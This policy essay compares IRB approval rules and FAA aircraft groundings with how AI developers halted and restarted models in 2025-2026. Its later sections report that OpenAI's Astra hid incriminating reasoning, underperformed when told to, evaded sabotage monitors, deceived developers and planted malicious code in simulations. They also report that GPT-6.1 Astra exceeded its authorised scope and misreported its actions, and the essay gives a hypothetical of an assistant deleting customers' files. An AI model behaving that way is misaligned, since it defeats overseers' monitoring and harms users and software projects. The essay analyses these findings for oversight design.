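A university's leaders can refuse a study that the institutional review board (IRB) has approved, perhaps because it costs too much. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* (45 CFR 46.112), they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved by an IRB". A university president who thinks the board is too cautious can offer it more evidence or a safer design, but can't overrule its rejection of a study.

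A suspension withdraws the board's approval, so the one-way rule also appears to stop officials from restarting a study that the board has halted. *Suspensions and Terminations* (2008), from UTHealth, the University of Texas's health centre in Houston, requires requests to restart a study suspended over risk to go to the next full board meeting. The board can restore its approval, add conditions or continue the suspension. At Marywood University, the provost or assistant provost can also suspend a study in an urgent situation, so more people can stop a study than restart it.

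| Who | Power to stop a study | Power to restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Can change the study at once to remove an immediate hazard | None while the board's approval is suspended |
| Institution's officials | Can refuse a study the board approved | Only if the board's approval is in force |
| Board | Can suspend or terminate its approval | Can lift its own suspension, but not a regulator's |
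| Regulator | Can suspend research across an institution | Can lift its own suspension, but each study still needs the board's approval |

The FDA's rules make a narrow exception for emergencies. A doctor can use an experimental treatment without the board's approval if a patient's life is in danger, no standard treatment is available and there is no time to get it. The doctor must report the use to the board within five working days, and any later use at that institution needs review. Most exception clauses in AI policies have no such limit on how often a developer can use them.

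The one-way rule has a gap because it requires approval from "an IRB", which need not be the board that said no. In 2009, GAO investigators submitted a study of a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, which do not belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. One approved it. A sponsor who could try all three would have needed only that approval, just as an AI developer who keeps retesting a model needs only one pass.

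### Johns Hopkins lost its permission to run studies

A board normally suspends one study at a time. A regulator can stop research across a whole institution if it no longer trusts the institution's boards.

In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a lung irritant, to study how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002), a student newspaper, reports that she entered intensive care on 9 May, five days after inhaling it, and died on 2 June.

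The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research funded by the health department, inspected the university in July. In its letter of 19 July, OHRP (2001) found that the board had approved the study without obtaining published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The first volunteer to inhale the drug had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The researchers gave the drug to more people before those symptoms had cleared and before telling the board. The board had the power to suspend the study over unexpected harm, but couldn't do so without knowing about the harm.

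OHRP also found that most new studies that needed discussion at a full board meeting had never been discussed at one. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP therefore suspended the university's assurance, its formal promise to follow the federal rules on human research. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001), suspending an assurance effectively stops all research that needs a board's review.

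The order covered federally funded research on people at the medical and nursing schools, the hospital and four affiliated institutions, but not the School of Public Health or the main Homewood campus. PBS's *Research Halt* put the total at 2,400 experiments involving 15,000 patients and volunteers. Bren (2001) wrote in the FDA's consumer magazine that Hopkins also agreed to suspend FDA-regulated studies that had no federal funding.

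The studies could not enrol anyone new unless OHRP agreed in advance that a case was extraordinary. People already taking part could continue only if doing so was in their best interests, as it might be for a patient receiving an experimental treatment for a fatal disease.

To get its assurance back, Hopkins had to produce satisfactory plans to:

- correct every fault OHRP had found, and have a full board meeting review each study that needed one
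- restructure its oversight, which OHRP expected to mean more boards and more people to chair them
- train board members, staff and researchers in the federal rules

Hopkins sent its plan on 21 July. The next day, in a second letter, OHRP (2001) accepted the plan and reinstated the assurance with restrictions. Studies eligible for a quicker form of review could resume if a board had properly approved them. Other studies could resume only if the minutes showed that a full board meeting had discussed and approved each one within the past year. The rest stayed suspended until a board had properly reviewed them. OHRP also required monthly progress reports.

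Bren reported that most studies resumed after three days. But most of the studies that needed review at a full board meeting had never had it, so many of the riskier ones must have waited longer. The conditions for ending the halt were sensible. Hopkins could regain its assurance with a credible plan, but a study without a proper review had to get one before it could restart. An AI developer that found a fault in its testing software could similarly suspend every model that relied on it, then restore those with sound results from other tests while it retested the rest.

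### Whether the Hopkins halt was too broad

The Baltimore Sun's *Hopkins Medicine moving past 'most taxing of years'* (2002) reported that Edward Miller, the dean of the medical school, called the measures "draconian" and described OHRP as a fledgling agency. Hopkins objected to stopping its other studies, but didn't deny that the asthma study had gone wrong. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that Hopkins's internal investigation had blamed the lead researcher and the board three days before the halt.

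Hopkins also argued that its boards did review studies properly, because a smaller group identified the important issues before each full meeting. OHRP replied that this group was doing the board's job. Hopkins had described its procedures in a report to OHRP seven months earlier, but OHRP said it could not tell from the documents how few studies reached a full meeting. Its inspectors discovered this only by spending three days on site, interviewing members and listening to recordings of meetings.

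The dean's complaint is partly fair, since Roche's death alone would not have justified stopping 2,400 studies. OHRP could also have let studies with a recorded full-board approval continue from the start, instead of adding that distinction three days later. But so many minutes were missing that OHRP could not readily tell which approvals were sound, and Hopkins was best placed to find out. OHRP had also told Hopkins in October 2000 that its boards' yearly reviews of continuing studies needed to be substantive. A brief, broad halt was a reasonable response to such poor records, provided OHRP narrowed it quickly.

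### Inspectors visit few boards and rarely restrict them

GAO's 2023 review covered about 2,300 US boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, while OHRP averaged about seven and reached less than 1% of the boards it oversees. According to GAO, OHRP said in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its work on a better way to choose which boards to inspect.

The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that boards had broken the rules in 42% of its own. Part of the gap exists because the FDA's figure leaves out lesser violations. OHRP also inspects more thoroughly, with teams of eight to ten people who examine 30 to 50 studies and watch one or two board meetings, while FDA inspectors sample up to three studies. OHRP's higher rate is not explained by the allegations that prompted two-thirds of its inspections,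 because the rate in its routine inspections was even higher, at 52%.

Few of these findings had severe consequences. Over the 12 years, the FDA required eight boards to take steps such as ceasing to approve new studies or enrol new participants. OHRP imposed no restrictions. In 2013, for example, it found that consent forms for a study of oxygen levels in premature babies had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in one group. It then put its enforcement on hold while it worked out how to define "reasonably foreseeable", and was still finalising the guidance in January 2023.

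Critics complain that the system checks paperwork more than safety. In its letters to boards, the FDA most often cited poor minutes and missing written procedures. Such faults can matter, as the missing minutes at Hopkins showed, but a board with good records can still make bad decisions. GAO found that neither agency had measured how well boards protect participants, partly because no validated measure exists. The agencies have since consulted experts but have not adopted a measure, so it is hard to say how much harm the boards prevent.

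Critics also say that many boards depend on income from the people they review. Independent boards reviewed 25% of the drug research in FDA data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. By then, two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share. Several experts told GAO that a for-profit board might try to please its clients by approving studies too readily. The FDA found serious violations in 7% of its inspections of independent boards and 4% of its inspections overall, but there are so few independent boards that the difference may be due to chance.

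University boards have a similar conflict, because their institutions earn money from research. In a 2015 survey that GAO cites, 25% of university board members with conflicts of interest had voted on a study despite the conflict. Some boards exclude staff who bring in business or research funding, and some independent boards also bar members from owning shares in the company. Developers could apply the same restrictions to the outside evaluators they pay and to their own safety reviewers.

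### Choosing who can stop and restart AI work

An AI developer has to decide whether its executives can approve what its safety reviewers refused. They can under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the chief executive makes the final decision. Under a one-way rule, the chief executive could still cancel or delay any release but would need the reviewers' agreement to go ahead.

The main objection is that reviewers may refuse too much, since people will blame them for a disaster but seldom credit them for a useful product. They may also be slow. A study cited by GAO found that full reviews took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards. The developer can reduce both problems by requiring reviewers to give written reasons, hear the team's reply and meet a deadline. The FDA's rules also allow only a full board, not a single reviewer, to reject a study. In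 contrast, OpenAI's newer rules for training runs give individuals a veto, which makes it easier for one mistaken reviewer to block a safe run.

A one-way rule is also weaker in a company policy than in law. A university appoints its own board, but it can't abolish the federal rule when the board refuses a study. A chief executive who can replace the reviewers or rewrite the policy can get around their veto, so the developer would need to give someone else control over the policy and the choice of reviewers.

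The other choice is whether the person who orders a stop can also lift it. If an engineer on duty can do both, everyone who wants the work to resume will pressure that engineer. If the engineer's manager can lift the stop alone, the engineer can do little more than object. Under a system modeled on the IRB rules, many people could stop the work, but only a committee could restart it, with a majority of its members present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. Executives could then extend a halt but not end it.

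An AI review committee would also need a wider remit than an IRB. Under FDA rules, an IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study, because its job is to protect the people in the study. Most of the people a dangerous AI model puts at risk are outside the company and have never agreed to take part.

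## Deciding when use may resume, from aircraft groundings

Research ethics boards decide who may restart a halted study. Aviation regulators must also decide what evidence they need before a repaired product can be used again, often while its owners lose money every day. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes these decisions. It approves each aircraft design before airlines can use it and can restrict the design later if a fault appears.

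### A directive usually says how to get back in the air

The FAA's main tool for aircraft already in service is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to their operators. eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the FAA to find that a product has an unsafe condition and that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of that design before issuing one. A bracket that tends to crack on every aircraft of the same model would qualify, but a single badly fitted tyre wouldn't.

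A directive lists the inspections, operating limits or repairs that address the danger, so it normally sets the conditions for flying again. For example, the operator may have to replace a certain part, install a certain software version, or inspect an area and repair any cracks. An operator that hasn't done so breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft.

Two directives from 2026 show that regulators can require inspections and repairs or only restrict when an aircraft flies. In June, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to inspect the wing spars, the main beams inside the wings, of 16 Airbus A380s and repair them if necessary, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus A380 Wing Spars Should be Inspected Urgently, EASA Says* (2026). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Canada Limited Partnership* (2026), which followed reports of engines stalling in freezing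 fog, requires airlines to add a prohibition to the flight manual that crews must follow in certain kinds of freezing fog. It requires no repairs, and the aircraft can keep flying in other weather.

Anyone can propose a different repair or a later deadline, but may use it only if the responsible FAA manager agrees that it is safe enough. The FAA can also let an operator fly an aircraft to a repair shop. These exceptions are much narrower than those in AI policies, because the company that wants one can't approve it itself. A directive still applies if the owner has modified the faulty area. A rule for AI models should work the same way, or a developer could escape a halt by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

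The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive for comment before issuing a final one. If the danger is imminent, it can skip that step and issue an emergency directive, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. It sends this directly to all known owners and operators of the affected aircraft. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that the order at first binds only the people who receive it, then binds everyone once the FAA publishes it in the Federal Register.

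The FAA can also issue an emergency order of prohibition, which grounds an aircraft model outright. It issued one for the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. The order didn't specify a repair that would end the grounding, because nobody yet knew what the repair would have to include.

### The FAA predicted more 737 MAX crashes and let it fly

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's approval.

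On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add flight manual instructions for a runaway stabiliser, which is when part of the tail moves without the pilot's command. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA removed the name MCAS from the draft in case an unfamiliar term confused pilots in an emergency. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, after many of them had asked about the crash.

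Airlines could comply with the directive by changing a manual, so the faulty software stayed in place and pilots had to overcome it. Boeing already had evidence that this might not work. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA.

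On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged with the emergency directive in force. Assuming that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, which it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years.

The prediction is a weaker case for grounding the MAX than it sounds, because the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If the 15 crashes are spread evenly over 144,000 aircraft-years (4,800 aircraft × 30 years), there is one crash every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft would fly for roughly 267 aircraft-years in the eight months until the fix, which gives about a 3% chance of a crash in that time.

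Someone who trusted the inputs might have accepted a 3% risk for a few months, but it was still around 35 times the limit that aircraft designers usually have to meet. They have to show that a catastrophic failure will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At 3,000 flight hours a year, one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years is one per 29 million hours.

The estimate's inputs were also doubtful. If one pilot in ten failed to respond properly, instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in four. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2019, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, pointed out that by the time of the estimate, MCAS had misfired on two known flights. The first crew recovered, and the second crashed the next day. Two flights are too few to establish a success rate, but they are poor support for one of 99%.

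The FAA also made the estimate before it knew much about the software. According to The Columbian, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers didn't fully understand MCAS until after the first crash. They began asking Boeing detailed questions in early January 2019, a month after the estimate.

### What the estimate triggered

The estimate went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office on 11 December. The estimate supported requiring Boeing to redesign MCAS, but it changed very little because the FAA had already decided on a redesign when it issued the November directive.

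The FAA did not ground the MAX, stop Boeing from delivering more or require pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing delivered nearly 150 between the first crash and the second, which brought the worldwide fleet to 387. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details of the estimate. In February 2019 he had described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". The FAA refused to tell the committee which of its senior officials had known about the estimate.

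Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA after both crashes, defended the decision at the December hearing. He said the agency hadn't known the root cause at the time, and that early data had also pointed to problems with maintenance and crew performance. Aerospace America reports that the FAA had believed the emergency directive was enough.

The first part of this defence is weak. Dickson later confirmed in writing that, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The final accident report took another year, but the FAA didn't need it to see that the same thing could happen again.

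The better argument for letting the MAX fly is that the wait for a fix would be short. But permission to keep flying during a repair should have limits. The FAA could have set a date for grounding the aircraft if the fix was late, frozen deliveries in the meantime, or decided in advance to ground the fleet if MCAS misfired again. An AI developer that keeps selling a faulty model while repairing it needs similar limits, because repairs often take longer than expected.

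### After the second crash, the FAA waited for proof of danger

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The next day, the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". China grounded the model that day and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the Ethiopian flight had moved in a similar way to the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018.

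The inspector general examined those three days in a 2023 report. Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the MAX sooner, and AP (2023) wrote that top officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, describing the same report, says the FAA was waiting for more detailed data and did not override an internal recommendation. One engineer had estimated in a draft analysis that the risk of deaths was 13 times the FAA's limit. The inspector general, quoted by Airlinerwatch (2023), explained that the engineer never finished the draft, and managers never reviewed it, because the detailed flight data weren't available.

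On either account, the MAX kept flying because nobody had yet proved that it was dangerous. A regulator can't ground every model after every crash, but it would have been reasonable to ground the MAX at once and make Boeing show that the second crash had a different cause. Two nearly new MAXs had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and the FAA knew that the software involved in the first crash had still not been fixed.

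HSToday reported that the inspector general advised the FAA to document how it makes grounding decisions and to revise its risk handbook. The FAA agreed to all seven of the report's recommendations. FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* covers a separate National Academy of Sciences review, which found that staff who used the FAA's risk method had too little training and that the public had limited access to the method's guidance.

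### The 737 MAX needed more than new software

Investigators identified seven safety issues that had played a role in the two crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA also asked a panel of specialists to review Boeing's repairs. They came from the FAA itself, the Air Force, NASA and a government transport research centre, and none had worked on the aircraft's original approval. One of them, Matthew Kiefer, described four changes to the software at the December 2019 hearing:

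- The software compares the aircraft's two angle sensors and switches off the automatic system if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It keeps track of any correction the pilot makes and returns to that setting afterwards.
- It limits how far the automatic system can push the nose down.
- The flight computers check each other's commands and switch off the automatic functions if the commands disagree.

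Regulators could test these changes directly. For example, engineers can check the first by feeding the computer sensor readings six degrees apart and seeing whether the system switches off.

On 18 November 2020, the FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding order and issued a directive setting out all the requirements for returning the aircraft to service. Each aircraft needed new flight-control software, new display software, a revised flight manual, rerouted wiring in the tail controls, a test of its angle sensors and a flight without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator, which Boeing had worked for years to avoid and recommended only in January 2020. The FAA also decided to inspect every newly built MAX itself instead of leaving this to Boeing.

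The exit condition therefore covered the design, each aircraft and the people who flew it. It took effect 16 months after the date by which the FAA had first expected a fix. Some of the requirements, such as the rerouted wiring, had little to do with MCAS. Reviewers presumably found more problems because they had time to examine the whole aircraft. If the fleet had still been flying, they would probably have been under more pressure to accept the first repair that worked.

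### Three later cases moved faster

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 MAX in mid-flight. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* records that the FAA grounded 171 of these aircraft the next day. The agency asked Boeing to revise its first inspection instructions, then had airlines inspect 40 aircraft so it could review the results. It approved the final instructions on 24 January. They required airlines to check the panel's bolts, guide tracks and fittings, tighten the fasteners and repair any damage. Alaska was flying the 737-9 again by 26 January.

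The FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production, and kept that limit long after the aircraft were flying again. It didn't let Boeing go from 38 a month to 42 until October 2025. Inspectors could confirm that the bolts on one aircraft were tight, but not that Boeing's factories had stopped leaving bolts out. An AI developer may likewise need two conditions for lifting restrictions after a failed check, one for the model and another for the process that produced it.

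The Airbus A320 case involved the largest fleet and the quickest repair. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly dropped in flight, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November, and airlines had to fix about 6,000 aircraft before carrying passengers on them again. Most only needed the previous software version reinstalled, which took two or three hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the fix.

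The halt was short because Airbus already had the repair ready. But the fleet had kept flying for four weeks after the JetBlue incident while Airbus looked for the cause.

The MD-11, an ageing cargo aircraft, was harder to repair. On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 lost its left engine and the pylon holding it to the wing while taking off from Louisville. The crash killed three crew members and twelve people on the ground, according to *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026), from the German aviation site aero.de. On Boeing's advice, UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s on 7 November. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day and extended it within a week to the older DC-10 family, which has a similar design.

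The directive banned flights until operators had inspected and repaired their aircraft by an FAA-approved method. No such method existed yet, but the FAA could still issue the order immediately because it had specified who would approve the repair.

In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's plan for the MD-11, which requires replacing the spherical bearing in the rear mount of each side pylon and inspecting more often, according to Particle News' *FAA Clears MD-11s After Boeing Fix as FedEx Restarts Flights*. Investigators had found fatigue cracks in that bearing, according to AvGeekery's *MD-11 Return to Service*. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* reported that FedEx returned its aircraft to service gradually as pilots completed refresher training. Nearly two months after the grounding ended, FedEx was flying four, had retired five and expected the remaining 25 back before the last quarter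 of the year, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx*. UPS had already retired its whole MD-11 fleet in January.

Some critics thought no repair was enough. In April, the office of Rep. McGarvey, who represents Louisville in Congress, called for the MD-11 to be permanently grounded because of its structural problems and declining use. Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reported in December that FedEx will retire its MD-11s by 2032 and has ordered 16 Boeing cargo jets.

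| Case | Aircraft affected | Time from event to order | Exit condition | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 387 | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | New software, wiring, tests and pilot training | Cleared after 20 months; flying in 2026 |
| 737-9 | 171 | 1 day | Inspection and repair of the door panels | Resumed after 3 weeks; flying in 2026 |
| A320 | About 6,000 | 29 days | Previous software version, or new hardware | Nearly all fixed in 3 days; flying in 2026 |
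| MD-11 | More than 50 at UPS and FedEx | 4 days | New bearings and more frequent inspections | Resumed after 6 months at FedEx; retired at UPS |

In a 2011 service letter, Boeing told airlines that it had reviewed failures of this MD-11 bearing and concluded that they would not endanger a flight, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. The letter was only advice. If Boeing had judged the failures to be an unsafe condition, the FAA would have had grounds for a binding directive 14 years before the crash. AI developers also usually decide for themselves whether a bad result is serious, so an outsider should review the results that they dismiss as well as the ones they act on.

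### An AI model is easier to withdraw but harder to clear

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer within minutes. It can also return customers to the previous version, as in the A320 repair, if it has kept that version available and the old model doesn't have the same fault. The repair doesn't require visits to 6,000 aircraft, and testers need to check only one copy of the repaired model because all the copies are identical. But a bad repair also reaches every customer at once. The developer can reduce that risk by bringing the model back gradually, as FedEx did with its aircraft.

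An airline that grounds its fleet because of a false alarm strands passengers and may need days to recover. An AI developer can often switch customers to another model and switch them back the next morning, so it has less reason to wait for more data before suspending a model. This does not apply when a customer, such as a hospital, has nothing to replace the model with.

None of this applies once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can download and copy them and run the model on a private computer. The FAA can reach aircraft owners because governments register aircraft, and an airline can't easily hide a jet, but nobody has a list of everyone who has a copy of a model's weights. A recall under the EU's AI Act could stop the developer from distributing the model, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have. For these models, any check that might justify a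 withdrawal has to take place before release.

Clearing a repaired model for return is difficult even when the developer controls every copy, because the AI industry has no common standard for the requirements it must meet. Even the EU's code of practice leaves the criteria to each developer. With a 737 MAX, by contrast, a mechanic can confirm that the plane has the right software and wiring, and a second mechanic would reach the same answer.

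Suppose a developer withdraws a coding assistant because it sometimes deleted customers' files without permission. Engineers retrain it, and it completes 200 new test tasks without deleting anything. With no failures in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so the assistant's true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At a million tasks a day, that would mean 15,000 wrongful deletions a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real work closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both.

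One developer might resume after 200 tests and another might insist on 30,000, and a customer would have no shared rule for judging which was right. The developer could make the number of tests matter less by changing the system around the model. If separate software blocks every deletion until the customer confirms it, engineers can inspect and test that software much as a mechanic checks a bolt. The retraining would still be worthwhile, but the decision to resume would no longer depend on it alone.

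## Carrying out a halt, as AI developers did in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back or restricted models over safety concerns. They made these decisions themselves, with no equivalent of the FAA to ground a model or approve its repair. They were following a written rule in some cases but not in others. This matters to customers and regulators, who can't count on a company to halt again if no rule requires it.

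### Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards

When Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which required training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added protection against sophisticated attackers other than governments.

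Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold. Anthropic explained that the policy also required them for any model it had not yet found to be far enough below one. The company didn't know whether Opus 4 needed these protections but couldn't rule it out, so the policy required them.

Anthropic described releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. That fits the evidence, but the policy didn't allow an ASL-2 release while it was unclear whether the model needed ASL-3. The only other option was to hold the model back until tests gave a clearer answer. The policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also implied that Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if later tests showed it was far enough below the threshold.

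Anthropic didn't announce any delay, because the safeguards were ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to start work on the safeguards even though its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, because it expected that a model in the near future might. If it had waited for a failed check, the same rule would have delayed the launch. Because no delay was needed, the case is weak evidence that Anthropic would delay a launch to follow a rule.

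### OpenAI halted part of its work on Astra

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work before Astra failed a check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

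After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused the frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes first.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

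The exit condition therefore applied to each activity separately, much as an airworthiness directive lets each aircraft fly once its operator has repaired it. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads had still not resumed. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, a sensible order because that work could help the rest resume.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, which is mostly right. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. But on 7 August the company had found only that Astra might have reached that level, and it cautiously treated that possibility as a failed check.

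The framework also calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, whereas the company stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether those controls counted as the missing standard. (The next section takes up alleged breaches.)

In its August announcements, OpenAI didn't name the person who decided on the delay. The framework gives the company's leadership the power to make that decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration, so the government learned of the delay but didn't order it.

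### The two-week training pause had a different cause

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra. On 1 September, it described the pause more specifically as a response to the incident. Someone who read only the August statement could easily conclude that the Critical threshold had triggered the pause.

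OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, though no published rule required it to. The company used the time to strengthen the isolation of its research environments, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring to more runs.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It first wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. OpenAI didn't say in either statement how much evidence of alignment it considered enough, so outsiders could not judge whether it had restarted the run too soon.

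OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and wrote that the security work had delayed its frontier research. The expense and delay suggest that the company wanted more than good publicity.

### Two days from a Critical finding to release

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected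 browser and ran commands on the host computer.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The short gap left outsiders almost no time to examine the claim, and OpenAI published the full system card only on the day of release. The gap doesn't mean the work was rushed, since OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards throughout August.

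OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It also trained the model to resist jailbreaks. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently 8.5% of the time, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters, monitoring and limits on access.

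The alignment results were mostly good. OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

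OpenAI's Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. This weakened the case for release because OpenAI was relying on similar monitors as a second layer of protection. There was no published rule for how far monitoring could deteriorate before OpenAI had to stop, and the company released the model while continuing to investigate.

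On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that the absence of failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute published its own simulations. Jackson reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it described as real.

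OpenAI did not withdraw Astra in response. The next day, 29 September, it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. OpenAI had no published rule for what to do if an outside tester got a bad result after release.

### OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it in late September. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it accurately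 reported what it had done.

The two failures are worse together. If a coding assistant deletes a folder without permission and admits it, the user can probably fix the problem. But the user may not find out until the backups have expired if the assistant reports that everything went to plan.

*OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no numerical limit for deception or for exceeding permissions, and does not require a model to match its predecessor. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by staying within scope. Judging by its published rules, OpenAI was not required to cancel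 the model.

A developer could write a rule for comparing a model with its predecessor, but it would have to define how much worse is too much. If a new model behaves exactly as well as the old one, and each of the two tests is equally likely to put either model ahead by chance, the new model would look worse on at least one test 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²). A developer that cancelled every such model would release very little, but if it decided after seeing the scores, it could excuse almost any small decline as noise.

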